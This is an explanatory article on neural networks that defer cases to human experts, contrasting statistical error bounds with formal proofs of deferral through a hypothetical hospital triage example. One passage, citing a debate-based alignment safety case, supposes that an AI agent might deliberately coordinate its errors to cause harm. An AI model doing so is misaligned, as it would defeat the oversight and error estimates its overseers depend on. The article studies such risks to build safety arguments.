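# Statistical guarantees and formal verification for neural networks that defer to humans

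## What deferral is and the two kinds of guarantee

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as labelling a chest X-ray "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Many classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable weights set by training on labelled examples. A classifier with deferral can instead hand the case to a human, whose decision becomes the decision of the whole system. Online platforms moderate content this way, with an algorithm that filters out the clear cases and moderators who screen the rest. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give this and the triage of X-rays for radiologists as motivating examples.

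Anyone who must vouch for the safety of a neural network that defers to humans will want to know how often the system errs overall and whether it hands over the cases a human must see. Learning theory and statistics address the first question by bounding the average error over a population of cases. Formal verification, which was developed for software and hardware, addresses the second by proving that a program behaves as required on every input of a stated kind. The two kinds of guarantee rest on different assumptions and are easy to confuse.

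### The router and its threshold

A hypothetical hospital uses a neural network to sort 100,000 patients a year into "urgent" and "routine" based on a few numeric measurements (age, oxygen saturation, heart rate and temperature). The network answers 80% of cases itself (its acceptance rate), and at most 1% of those answers are wrong (its selected risk). It defers the other 20% to clinicians, who get 95% of them right. The hospital is especially concerned about infants with an oxygen saturation below 85%, who make up 0.1% of cases, or 100 patients a year.

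The router is the part of the system that chooses between the network's answer and the clinician's. In the simplest design, the network's last layer produces a probability for each class, the largest of these is the network's confidence, and the router defers whenever confidence falls below a threshold. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) describes a slightly more flexible version for two classes. The network gives each patient a score between 0 and 1 for "urgent". The system answers "routine" if the score is below a lower threshold, answers "urgent" if it is above an upper one, and defers to the clinician if it is in between. The two thresholds don't have to be equally far from one half, which is useful when a missed emergency does more harm than a false alarm.

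Deferral predates modern neural networks by decades. C. K. Chow worked at the Burroughs Corporation on machines that read characters printed in magnetic ink on cheques, and in 1957 added a rejection channel for ambiguous readings. Chow gave the rule its familiar form in a second paper in 1970 (both are reprinted in Agrawala's 1977 *Machine Recognition of Patterns*). The machine accepts a character if the most likely class has a probability of at least $1-t$ given the reading, and otherwise sends it for "rescan or manual inspection". No other rule with the same error rate rejects fewer characters.

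The constant $t$ is the loss assigned to a rejection when a correct answer has a loss of 0 and an error has a loss of 1. It is also an upper bound on the selected risk, since every accepted character has a chance of at most $t$ of being wrong.

A confidence threshold of 0.99 would give the hospital its 1% if the network's probabilities were the true ones, but they are only estimates. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, a paper from 2000, shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes using a separate threshold for each class. The hospital therefore has to measure its selected risk by counting errors on patients whose correct category it knows, because the threshold alone doesn't determine that risk.

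A designer can avoid assigning a loss to rejection by either capping the selected risk and maximizing the acceptance rate, or setting a minimum acceptance rate and minimizing the selected risk. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that these two formulations and Chow's all lead to the same kind of strategy, in which the classifier gives the answer with the smallest expected loss and the answer is accepted when that loss is below a threshold. The formulations differ only in how the threshold is set. The paper calls selected risk "selective risk" and acceptance rate "coverage".

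All of this concerns inputs whose classes are hard to tell apart. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) calls deferring on such inputs ambiguity rejection and separates it from novelty rejection, where the system declines inputs unlike those it trained on. If the training data included few infants, the hospital would want the network to defer on them because they are unfamiliar, but the definition of confidence doesn't require it to be low on unfamiliar inputs.

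### From abstaining to deferring

Abstention means the network declines to answer, without specifying what happens to the case next. The case might go to a human expert, to a more powerful model or back for more data (*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, 2025). In deferral, a particular human decides the case, and that human's mistakes count as the system's mistakes.

The change alters which cases the network should keep. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, who introduced the term "learning to defer", give the example of a network that is poor at detecting non-pigmented melanoma. A rule based on confidence would pass those patients to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at detecting it, the patients do better with the network's uncertain answer. Conversely, where the doctor is excellent, the network should hand over even cases on which it is fairly confident. Madras and colleagues proved that the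 older reject option is the special case in which the human has the same loss on every example. That describes a human who is infallible or whose errors do not depend on the patient, which is hardly true of clinicians.

Deferral in this sense is also narrower than human oversight in general, because either the network or the human decides each case. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) distinguishes this from arrangements in which the human always decides and the machine selects what information the human sees. A clinician who reads the network's recommendation and then makes their own decision is an example of the second arrangement, which the formulas below do not cover.

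### The deferral loss and the best possible rule

Let $X$ be a patient's measurements, $Y$ the category the patient actually needed, and $M$ the clinician's decision. The classifier $h$ maps measurements to a category. The router $r$ maps them to 0 (the network answers) or 1 (the network defers). The deferral loss for one expert, in the form that Mozannar and Sontag use, is

$$L(h,r)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbf{1}\{h(X)\neq Y\}\,\mathbf{1}\{r(X)=0\}+\big(\mathbf{1}\{M\neq Y\}+c(X)\big)\,\mathbf{1}\{r(X)=1\}\Big].$$

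The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over patients and over the clinicians' decisions. A case that the network keeps adds 1 if the network is wrong. A deferred case adds 1 if the clinician is wrong, plus an optional fee $c(X)$ for the clinician's time. With no fee, the deferral loss is the error rate of network and clinicians together:

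| Who decides | Cases a year | Error rate | Errors a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 80,000 | at most 1% | at most 800 |
| Clinicians | 20,000 | 5% | 1,000 |
| Whole system | 100,000 | at most 1.8% | at most 1,800 |

The invented figures are optimistic but not absurd. In one experiment, Mozannar and Sontag trained a network to sort small photographs into ten categories and to defer to a simulated annotator, whose answers they drew from real crowdworkers' labels. The annotator was right on about 95.2% of images overall. The network kept about 52% of the images and was right on 99.2% of those, and the combined accuracy was 96.3%, so the annotator must have been right on only about 93% of the images it received. The hospital's 95% therefore has to refer to deferred cases, because a clinician's accuracy on all patients would probably be higher.

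Which router makes the deferral loss as small as possible? Because the loss is an average over patients, one can minimise it separately for each set of measurements $x$. Let $\eta_y(x)$ be the true probability that a patient with measurements $x$ belongs in category $y$, and $\alpha(x)$ the probability that the clinician is right about such a patient. If the network answers, its best choice is the likeliest category, and it errs with probability $1-\max_y \eta_y(x)$. If it defers, the expected cost is $1-\alpha(x)+c(x)$. So the best rule is to defer when

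$$\alpha(x)-c(x)\;\geq\;\max_y \eta_y(x),$$

or, without a fee, when the clinician's chance of being right on this input is at least that of the best class. At equality the choice makes no difference to the loss. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, use the same comparison for several experts, with the best expert in place of the only one.

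Suppose the likeliest category for one patient has a probability of 0.97, and the clinician would be right with probability 0.99. The best rule is to defer. For another patient the figures are 0.70 and 0.60, so the network should answer, even though it has a 30% chance of being wrong. With a confidence threshold of 0.95, the network would wrongly answer for the first patient and defer on the second. That threshold would be the best rule only if the clinicians had a 95% chance of being right on every patient, which is Madras and colleagues' special case.

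Nobody knows $\eta$ and $\alpha$ exactly, so a training procedure has to estimate them or learn the comparison directly. It does so through a surrogate loss, because the deferral loss itself is too hard to optimise. The clinician sees the patient, but the network receives only a few measurements, so $\alpha(x)$ averages over everything the clinician notices that the measurements leave out. Two patients with identical measurements therefore get the same routing, even if the clinician could see that one is much sicker.

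### The two guarantees

A statistical guarantee is a statement about the average. Let $S$ be a sample of past patients with their measurements, their true categories and the clinicians' decisions, and let $B$ be a bound on the loss, either chosen in advance or computed from the sample. The guarantee has the form

$$\Pr_{S}\big[\,L(h,r)\leq B\,\big]\;\geq\;1-\delta .$$

For the hospital, the guarantee might be that, with probability at least 95% over the sample, the deferral loss is at most 1.8%. If we replace $L$ with the selected risk, the sample doesn't need to include the clinicians' decisions.

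Both the next patient and the sample in this statement are random. The loss is averaged over the next patient, and $\delta$ is the probability of drawing a sample so unrepresentative that the bound is false. The distribution of patients and the way clinicians respond to a given patient are fixed but unknown. The network is also fixed if the hospital freezes it before testing it on fresh patients. In the bound that Mozannar and Sontag prove for two-class problems, however, the classifier and router are learned from the sample used in the bound, so they vary with it. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the loss of the learned pair exceeds that of the best available pair by no more than a margin that shrinks as the sample grows.

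The 5% value of $\delta$ is the rate at which the procedure would produce false bounds over many repetitions, not any patient's risk of a wrong decision. Once the hospital has drawn its sample and computed its bound, that bound is either true or false.

Verified deferral is a statement about every input in a region. Let $R$ be the set of measurements that describe an infant with a saturation below 85%, with the other measurements anywhere in their permitted ranges. The guarantee is

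$$\forall x\in R:\quad r(x)=1,$$

that is, for all $x$ in $R$ the router outputs "defer". If the router is a threshold $\tau$ on confidence, this amounts to saying that the network's largest class probability stays below $\tau$ everywhere in $R$.

The statement fits the general form of neural network verification given in *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023), in which every input that satisfies a precondition must lead to an output that satisfies a postcondition. Here the precondition is membership of $R$ and the postcondition is deferral. Most work in the field has studied a different property, local robustness, which requires the network to give the same correct class for all inputs within a small distance of a given one. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) describes the region for this ordinary kind of verification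 as a bounded box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input variable. A region defined by a few ranges of vital signs fits that description well.

Testing cannot establish such a claim, because each test covers one input and $R$ contains infinitely many if the measurements are continuous. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes how verifiers search for a counterexample, which for the hospital would be a set of readings in $R$ that the network answers itself. If none can exist, the property holds. A sound verifier never reports a false property as proved. A complete one, in Kwiatkowska and Zhang's definition, also never returns "unknown", and reports a violation only where there is one. Soundness is essential for a safety claim. An incomplete verifier may fail to prove a true property, which is inconvenient but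 does not mislead anyone.

The second guarantee involves no randomness. The weights, the threshold and the region $R$ are fixed, and $x$ ranges over all of $R$, including combinations of readings that no living infant will ever show. The guarantee does not involve the distribution of patients, the true category $Y$ or the clinician's decision $M$. The proof therefore still holds if the patient population changes, whereas the statistical bound holds for the distribution the sample was drawn from. Retraining the network or changing the threshold requires a new proof. The proof covers only routing, so the clinician who receives the infant may still make the wrong decision.

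The requirement to defer on $R$ also does not follow from the deferral loss. If the network were better than the clinicians on these infants, the best rule would leave them to the network, and forcing deferral would add errors. The hospital might still require deferral because it doubts its estimates for such a small group, or because its clinical policy requires a human to see these patients. The infants are 0.1% of cases, so without a fee, sending all of them to clinicians can raise or lower the deferral loss by at most 0.1 percentage points.

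## Choosing the safety claim to be supported

A hospital that installs a network that defers to humans will probably want it to "ask a human when it is unsure". Evidence can't support this claim until "unsure" is defined. If it means that confidence is below a set threshold, the claim is true of every network that defers below its threshold, even one that is confidently wrong about half its patients. If it means "likely to be wrong", the claim is about how often the network errs on the cases it decides itself. It could also mean "faced with a kind of patient that it shouldn't judge", in which case the claim has to specify which kinds of patient those are.

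Engineers in aviation and nuclear power address this problem by writing a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adapts the practice to AI. It separates the claim, which must be true or false of a particular object, from the evidence and from the argument that connects the two. In the hospital's case, the object is one network with fixed weights and a fixed threshold. The hospital should claim a property of that network that a count of errors or a counterexample could show to be false.

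### Five claims

The hospital's wish could stand for any of five claims, and the hospital may need several of them.

The broadest claim limits the error rate over a year to at most 1% of the network's own answers, or at most 1.8% of all decisions if we include the clinicians' mistakes. Somebody has to choose these numbers. Levy and Perl (2026) point out in *Bounding the Black Box* that the EU's AI Act and the main American and Council of Europe frameworks all require high-risk systems to be safe, but none gives a figure for acceptable risk. They propose that a public authority first set an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it applies to, and engineers then test the system against both. The hospital can follow the same order by writing down its 1% limit before it sees any test results.

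An error rate also depends on how often each kind of patient turns up. The same network will make more errors at a hospital that sees more of the patients it gets wrong. Software engineers call these patient frequencies the operational profile. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) includes the profile in its reliability estimates for this reason.

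A claim about a named group, such as the infants with a saturation below 85%, needs its own evidence. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) reports that abstaining on low-confidence cases raises average accuracy but tends to help groups that already have high accuracy the most. The average can rise while accuracy in the worst-off group falls. The effect is strongest when a network has learned a spurious correlation, meaning a pattern that holds for most people but not for that group. Evidence about a small group also builds up slowly, since the hospital would take three years to see 300 of these infants. If it tested the network on all 300 and found no errors, the usual 95% upper bound on the error rate would still be about 1%.

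The claim that the network defers on every such infant is the statement $\forall x\in R: r(x)=1$ from the previous section, and a single counterexample refutes it.

Tampering makes deferral harder to guarantee, because the readings that reach the network may not be the patient's true ones. Kwiatkowska and Zhang show a dashboard camera image in which changing one pixel to green makes a network classify a red traffic light as green. At the hospital, suppose that an attacker can shift the saturation reading by up to 3 percentage points. An infant at 84% may then reach the network as 87%, which is outside $R$. The claim therefore has to cover the altered inputs as well:

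$$\forall x\in R,\ \forall x' \text{ with } d(x,x')\leq\epsilon:\quad r(x')=1,$$

where $d$ measures the size of the change and $\epsilon$ is the largest change the claim allows for. This amounts to deferral on a larger region, made up of the perturbation balls around all the points of $R$. If only the saturation can change, the larger region is simply infants with a reading below 88%. An attacker who can rewrite the patient's age, however, can move an infant out of it altogether.

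All of this helps the infant only if the clinician who receives the case makes a good decision in time, which is a separate claim about people. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, make a similar separation for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. Their training method relies on people, or a simulation of people, to judge debates between AI systems. They list good human input as a separate assumption and expect it to be one of the hardest parts of the case to establish.

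### Why neither guarantee implies the other

A selected risk of 1% on 80,000 answered cases allows 800 errors a year. Suppose the network answers for all 100 infants in $R$, the patients the hospital is most worried about, and gets every one wrong. The statistical guarantee would still hold if the network made no more than 700 errors on the other 79,900 patients it answers for.

A stricter bound would help only a little. The 100 infants would be 0.125% of the answered cases, so a bound just below that figure would rule out wrong answers about all 100 but not about 99 of them. Even a selected risk of zero would not show that the network defers when it should. It could answer correctly for every infant and still break the hospital's rule that a human must see these patients.

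Conversely, a network that provably defers on all of $R$ may be wrong on every input outside $R$. If it answers 80,000 cases, all 80,000 answers could be wrong and the proof would still hold. A network that defers on every input also satisfies the requirement. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, make the same point about runtime monitors, which check each input and warn when the network might be wrong. A monitor that warns on every input makes the network safe, but also makes it perform badly.

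The proof does settle one question about errors: the network gives no wrong answers in $R$, because it gives no answers there.

| Claim | What a statistical bound can do | What a proof of deferral can do | Further premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate over a year | Support it directly | Exclude wrong answers by the network in $R$ only | The sample is representative of future patients |
| Error rate in a named group | Support it, given enough cases from the group | Exclude wrong answers by the network, if the whole group is in $R$ | The records identify the group correctly |
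| Deferral on every input in a region | Limit how often it fails | Establish it | The region contains the patients who need a human |
| Deferral under tampering | Cover random noise, but not an attacker's choice of input | Establish it for changes up to a stated size | The attacker cannot make larger changes |
| Good outcome after deferral | Support it, if the sample records the clinicians' decisions | Nothing | The clinician is competent and has time to act |

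A larger sample does not turn a statistical bound into a guarantee for every input. Without assumptions about the distribution, no finite sample can give a useful bound for each input.

RoMA, the statistical tool that Levy and Perl recommend, changes an input at random many times, within a fixed limit, and uses the network's confidence scores to estimate how likely such a change is to cause an error. On aircraft collision-avoidance networks of about 300 neurons, small enough for an exact calculation, its estimates were within 1% of the true probabilities. Because the changes are random, the resulting certificate does not cover malicious attacks, as Levy and Perl say explicitly. If one alteration in a million gets an infant past the router, random changes will almost never include it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time.

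### When an average is the right target

An average is a sensible target when there are many cases, the errors do similar amounts of harm, and the hospital can recover from them. If the network marks a sprained ankle as urgent, a clinician loses a few minutes, and what matters is how often this happens.

Paul Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* (2021) gives a more precise condition. Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much. Let $\rho$ be the most that any single decision can change the total outcome, and $k$ the number of decisions the system makes before it can learn from the results of a given one. The aim is to keep the total shortfall from an ideal system over $T$ decisions to at most the order of $\rho k\sqrt{T}$. The shortfall per decision then shrinks as $T$ grows, but the bound is useful only if $\rho k$, the damage possible before retraining,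 is small compared with everything at stake.

If the hospital retrains monthly, the network answers about 6,700 cases before the hospital can correct it. That is acceptable for ankle cases, but for an infant in respiratory failure, $\rho$ is the loss of a life, which retraining can't reverse. Because $\rho$ is a maximum over all decisions, 100 infants a year are enough to make the whole deployment high-stakes unless the hospital handles them separately.

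Small harms can also add up. Christiano warns that a situation could deteriorate through thousands of small changes that humans don't understand. Buhl and colleagues therefore require, in addition to a low error rate, a claim that the system cannot cause an unacceptable outcome at that rate. They conservatively assume that each error has the worst possible result, since an AI agent might coordinate its errors. The hospital's network doesn't coordinate its errors, but they may share a cause, and 800 errors during one epidemic would be much worse than 800 spread over a year.

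Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, observe that nearly all the theory of sequential decision-making assumes that a system can recover from any error, often by limiting the loss. They remove that limit, so a single error can be irreparable. In their model, a system gets a payoff of 0 if it abstains and at most 1 if it acts, but acting can lose any amount. Suppose the payoff from acting is $1-L\lVert x\rVert$, where $\lVert x\rVert$ is the distance of the input from familiar ones and $L$ is a positive constant. The expected loss from always acting on the first input, compared with the best choice, is then at least $L\,\mathbb{E}\lVert x\rVert-1$. If very unfamiliar inputs are common enough for the average distance to be infinite, this loss is also infinite, and no later success can make up for it.

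The deferral loss misses such differences because it counts every error as 1. The hospital could instead count a wrong answer about one of these infants as 1,000 ordinary errors. Getting all 100 wrong would then add 1.25 to the average loss per answered case, 125 times the 0.01 that the original bound allows. So part of the problem is the loss rather than averaging. But the estimate of the new average would depend on very few patients. Even if the network answered all 100 infants' cases, a random sample of 1,000 answered cases would have a 29% chance of containing none of them. And if the hospital thinks that no number of sprained ankles is as bad as one missed infant, no finite weight is large enough.

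Regulators of older technologies have had to make the same choice. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates risks from work activities, including gas supply, contrasts criteria that weigh total benefits against costs with criteria that limit the risk to any individual. In the five years to 1999, the average yearly risk of death from gas use in Great Britain was 1 in 1,510,000, below the one in a million that HSE treats as broadly acceptable. Tenants whose landlords skipped safety checks were at greater risk, so HSE responded with enforcement and publicity despite the low average. HSE also acknowledges that individual limits can force decisions based on unrealistic worst cases. A proof of deferral can likewise fail because of a combination of readings that no infant will ever have.

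The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires both kinds of claim. Under *AC 25.1309-1B*, its guidance on aircraft systems, a catastrophic failure must have an average probability on the order of $10^{-9}$ per flight hour or less, and no single failure may be catastrophic, "regardless of its probability". The second requirement resembles verified deferral because it covers every member of a class, however rare. The FAA also says that a calculation alone is generally not enough to show that a catastrophe is sufficiently improbable.

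The $10^{-9}$ figure does not transfer easily to AI. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) stresses that the figure is a target for the safety argument, not a measured rate. It argues that AI alignment has no comparable figure because researchers lack base rates, stable systems and a manageable list of failure modes. The hospital's network is much simpler, but at 100,000 patients a year, it would take 10,000 years to see a billion cases.

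Some researchers doubt that claims about every input are the right goal for neural networks. Dong and colleagues argue that yes-or-no verification of extreme cases is neither necessary nor realistic, since every application has some acceptable level of risk. Bensalem and colleagues consider a deterministic guarantee of safety infeasible because the environment is too uncertain. These objections are strong against a claim that the network is always *right*, but weaker against a claim that it always defers on $R$, because deferral requires the same output for every input in the region, whatever the patient's true category. A designer could achieve this with a fixed rule placed in front of the network.

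### A proof about the wrong region

The more serious objection to verified deferral is that a proof offers no protection if it covers the wrong region. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that formal verification gives a 100% guarantee only "given specified assumptions". For the hospital, the main assumption is that $R$ contains the infants who need a human.

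Suppose the network takes saturation as a percentage, but the engineer who writes the specification enters the limit as 0.85 instead of 85. The region then contains only infants with a saturation below 0.85%. The verifier may well correctly prove that the network defers on all of them, but the proof will not apply to any living patient.

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) points out that statistical guarantees, like formal proofs, need to be checked again if the cases they are meant to cover change. If the hospital's clinicians later decide that infants with a saturation of up to 88% also need a human, the old proof remains true but does not cover the additional infants.

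The hospital can catch some of these mistakes by counting the past patients in $R$ who needed a human. With the limit entered as 0.85, the count would be zero. The check is harder to design for images, where no short list of ranges describes an infant in distress.

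## Training a network to defer: what the theory bounds

The hospital's statistical evidence starts with training, because the router has to learn from past patients which cases the clinicians judge better than the network does. Ideally, training would find the weights with the lowest deferral loss on those patients. In practice, an algorithm changes the weights in small steps, each time calculating how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss and then moving the weights in the direction that lowers it.

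This fails for the deferral loss, which depends only on the final decisions. Suppose the network assigns an urgent patient a 0.40 probability of being urgent and therefore answers "routine". A small step that raises the probability to 0.41 leaves the answer wrong and the loss at 1, so the algorithm gets no signal that the step helped. The loss jumps to 0 only when the answer changes to "urgent". *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2025) gives these jumps as the reason minimising the deferral loss is intractable for most kinds of model.

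Training therefore minimises a surrogate loss, which changes smoothly with the weights. This helps only if a low surrogate loss also means a low deferral loss, and most of the theory is about when that is true.

### "Defer" as an extra class

Mozannar and Sontag gave the network one more output. For $K$ classes it computes scores $g_1,\dots,g_K$ and a score $g_\perp$ for "defer". The softmax function turns them into probabilities $q_i=e^{g_i}/\sum_k e^{g_k}$ that sum to 1, and the system takes the option with the highest probability. For a past patient with true category $y$ and clinician's decision $m$, the surrogate loss is

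$$-\log q_y-\mathbf{1}\{m=y\}\log q_\perp .$$

The first term falls as the true category gets more probability. The second term applies only if the clinician was right, and it falls as "defer" gets more probability. If the clinician was wrong, the loss is just cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers.

To see why this leads to the best rule, average the loss over all patients with the same measurements $x$. With $\eta_y(x)$ and $\alpha(x)$ as before, the average is

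$$-\sum_y \eta_y(x)\log q_y-\alpha(x)\log q_\perp .$$

The coefficients add up to $1+\alpha(x)$, and a sum of this form is smallest when the probabilities are proportional to the coefficients, so the optimal outputs are $q_y=\eta_y/(1+\alpha)$ and $q_\perp=\alpha/(1+\alpha)$. The denominators are equal, so "defer" has the largest output exactly when the clinician's chance of being right exceeds the probability of the most likely class. For the earlier patient, the network has a 0.97 chance of being right and the clinician has a 0.99 chance. The optimal outputs are 0.487 for the most likely class and 0.497 for "defer", so the network defers.

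*Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) shows how to extend other classification losses to deferral similarly, provided that minimising those losses leads to the best classifier.

The decisions are right at the optimum, but the outputs are hard to interpret. The estimate of the clinician's accuracy is $q_\perp/(1-q_\perp)$, which exceeds 1 whenever $q_\perp$ is above one half. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, trained a network with a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on five classes of photographs and 20% of the time on five others. For 39.4% of the test images, the estimated chance that the expert was right exceeded 100%.

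Their alternative replaces the single softmax with $K+1$ separate yes-or-no questions: one for each class, and one about whether the expert would be right. The logistic function $\sigma(g)=1/(1+e^{-g})$ converts each score into a probability, and the loss adds up the errors on all the questions:

$$-\log\sigma(g_y)-\sum_{k\neq y}\log\big(1-\sigma(g_k)\big)-\mathbf{1}\{m=y\}\log\sigma(g_\perp)-\mathbf{1}\{m\neq y\}\log\big(1-\sigma(g_\perp)\big).$$

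$\sigma(g_\perp)$ now estimates $\alpha(x)$ directly and can't exceed 1. The average gap between the expert's estimated and actual accuracy was 3.01%, compared with 7.58% for the softmax version, even with its estimates capped at 100%.

The drawback is that the class probabilities no longer have to sum to 1. Montreuil and colleagues give an example where three classes get 0.77, 0.73 and 0.69 and the expert gets 0.70. The system answers the case itself, although its scores barely separate the three classes. A softmax over the same class scores would give the leading class only about 0.40, so the system would defer.

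### Consistency

Let $f$ stand for all the scores a network computes, from which both its answers and its routing follow. Let $L(f)$ be its deferral loss and $\Phi(f)$ its average surrogate loss, and let $L^*$ and $\Phi^*$ be the lowest values that any functions could reach. A surrogate is Bayes-consistent if, for every sequence of systems $f_1,f_2,\dots$,

$$\Phi(f_n)-\Phi^*\to 0\quad\text{implies}\quad L(f_n)-L^*\to 0 .$$

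Driving either surrogate loss above to its minimum also drives the deferral loss to its minimum. This result applies only in the limit, and it assumes that training can reach any function.

The fixed architecture of a real network can matter a great deal. Mozannar and Sontag simulated 200 data sets with two groups of cases and an expert who was as good as possible on one of them. They restricted the classifier and the router to linear boundaries, so the best strategy was for the classifier to concentrate on the group that the expert handled badly. Their consistent loss did no better than training a classifier without regard to the expert and then comparing confidences. A modified loss, which doesn't train the classifier on cases the expert gets right, beat that baseline by 6.39 percentage points on average, but Verma and Nalisnick point out that it is not consistent.

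Researchers have therefore looked for guarantees that refer to the available set of networks, $\mathcal{H}$. Let $L^*_{\mathcal{H}}$ and $\Phi^*_{\mathcal{H}}$ be the lowest losses within $\mathcal{H}$. In the definition that Mao and colleagues use, an H-consistency bound holds for every $f$ in $\mathcal{H}$ and every distribution of cases:

$$L(f)-L^*_{\mathcal{H}}+\mathcal{M}_L(\mathcal{H})\;\leq\;\Gamma\big(\Phi(f)-\Phi^*_{\mathcal{H}}+\mathcal{M}_\Phi(\mathcal{H})\big).$$

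Here $\Gamma$ is a non-decreasing concave function with $\Gamma(0)=0$, often a constant times the square root of its argument. Unlike consistency alone, the bound applies to a network whose training stopped short of the optimum.

The two $\mathcal{M}$ terms are minimizability gaps. For the deferral loss,

$$\mathcal{M}_L(\mathcal{H})=L^*_{\mathcal{H}}-\mathbb{E}_X\Big[\inf_{f\in\mathcal{H}}L(f\mid X)\Big],$$

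where $L(f\mid x)$ is the expected loss on patients with measurements $x$. The gap compares the best single network in $\mathcal{H}$ with an imaginary system that could pick a different network from $\mathcal{H}$ for each patient. Suppose $\mathcal{H}$ contains only two networks, neither of which ever defers: one always answers "urgent" and the other always answers "routine". If half the patients are clearly urgent and half clearly routine, each network is wrong half the time, while picking the right one for each patient would give no errors. The gap is 0.5.

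The surrogate's gap is inside $\Gamma$, so the right-hand side may be large even after perfect training within $\mathcal{H}$. The problem is smaller for a rich family of networks, because the gap is at most the amount by which the best network in $\mathcal{H}$ falls short of the best possible rule. If $\mathcal{H}$ contains every function, both gaps are zero and the bound implies Bayes-consistency.

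*Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) introduced a family of surrogates with such bounds for several experts. They generalise Mozannar and Sontag's loss and share one of its weaknesses. Even if some network in $\mathcal{H}$ has zero deferral loss, minimising the surrogate over $\mathcal{H}$ may not find it. A surrogate that always does is called realizable H-consistent. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) gave losses with both properties for one expert, and Mao and colleagues constructed realizable H-consistent losses for several experts in 2025. The hospital will rarely have a zero-loss system, since its clinicians misjudge 5% of the cases they receive. Still, the property rules out the kind of failure seen in the two-group simulation whenever a perfect division of labour exists.

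A hospital that already has a trained classifier may want to add only a router. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, 2025) also proves H-consistency bounds for this two-stage arrangement, but the router can't improve the classifier itself. Suppose the best class has a 90% chance of being right, the frozen classifier picks a class with a 30% chance, and the clinician has an 80% chance. The router's best choice is to defer, which is 10 percentage points less likely to be right than the best possible rule.

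### Several experts and the decoupled loss

Suppose the hospital can send cases either to its general clinicians or to a neonatologist. With $J$ experts, let $\alpha_j(x)$ be the probability that expert $j$ is right. The rule for one expert carries over: the network should answer if

$$\max_y \eta_y(x)\;\geq\;\max_j \alpha_j(x),$$

and otherwise send the case to the expert with the highest $\alpha_j(x)$. Fees enter as they do with one expert.

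The rule needs two different kinds of quantity. The class probabilities must sum to 1, but the experts' accuracies need not, since all of them may be right. Montreuil and colleagues built their 2026 surrogate around this difference. A softmax produces class probabilities $p_y(x)$, and a separate logistic output for each expert produces an estimate $u_j(x)$ of that expert's accuracy. Both parts can share the earlier layers of the network. With $t_j=1$ if expert $j$ was right about the case and 0 otherwise, the loss is

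$$-\log p_y(x)-\frac{\lambda}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\Big(t_j\log u_j(x)+(1-t_j)\log\big(1-u_j(x)\big)\Big).$$

The constant $\lambda>0$ is the total weight of the expert terms, and each term has weight $\lambda/J$. No expert's estimate appears in the class term or in another expert's term, which is why Montreuil and colleagues call the loss decoupled. Over all possible functions, the loss reaches its minimum at $p_y=\eta_y$ and $u_j=\alpha_j$, so the estimates need no rescaling.

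Their Theorem 10 bounds the damage when the estimates are not exact. For any distribution of cases,

$$L(f)-L^*\;\leq\;\max\Big\{\sqrt{2},\sqrt{2J/\lambda}\Big\}\,\sqrt{\Phi(f)-\Phi^*}\,.$$

The proof first shows that, for given measurements, the excess surrogate loss is a weighted sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences between the true probabilities and the estimates. This divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only if they are equal.

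Next, the proof shows that a routing or classification mistake raises the expected loss by at most twice the largest estimation error. For the earlier patient, the network has a 0.70 chance of being right and the clinician 0.60. If the estimates are 0.64 and 0.66, each is off by 0.06, and the network wrongly defers. This raises the expected loss by 0.10, within the limit of 0.12.

Pinsker's inequality then limits each estimation error to the square root of half its divergence. Because the square root is concave, the same bound holds between the average error and the average divergence over patients.

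If $\lambda=J$, the constant is $\sqrt2$, so with an excess surrogate loss of 0.005, the excess deferral loss is at most $\sqrt{2}\times\sqrt{0.005}=0.10$. With eight experts and $\lambda=1$, the constant is 4 and the bound rises to about 0.28 for the same excess surrogate loss. The theorem doesn't limit the excess surrogate loss that training will reach with a given $\lambda$, so the smaller constant alone is no reason to make $\lambda$ as large as possible.

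### What the hospital can conclude from the bound

An excess of 0.10 would mean 10,000 additional errors among 100,000 patients, while the hospital's limit for the whole system is 1,800. Because the bound grows with the square root of the surrogate excess, training must cut that excess to a quarter to halve the bound. Guaranteeing at most 100 additional errors a year would require a surrogate excess of 0.0000005. The guarantee would still cover only the average, so all 100 errors could fall on the infants with low oxygen saturation.

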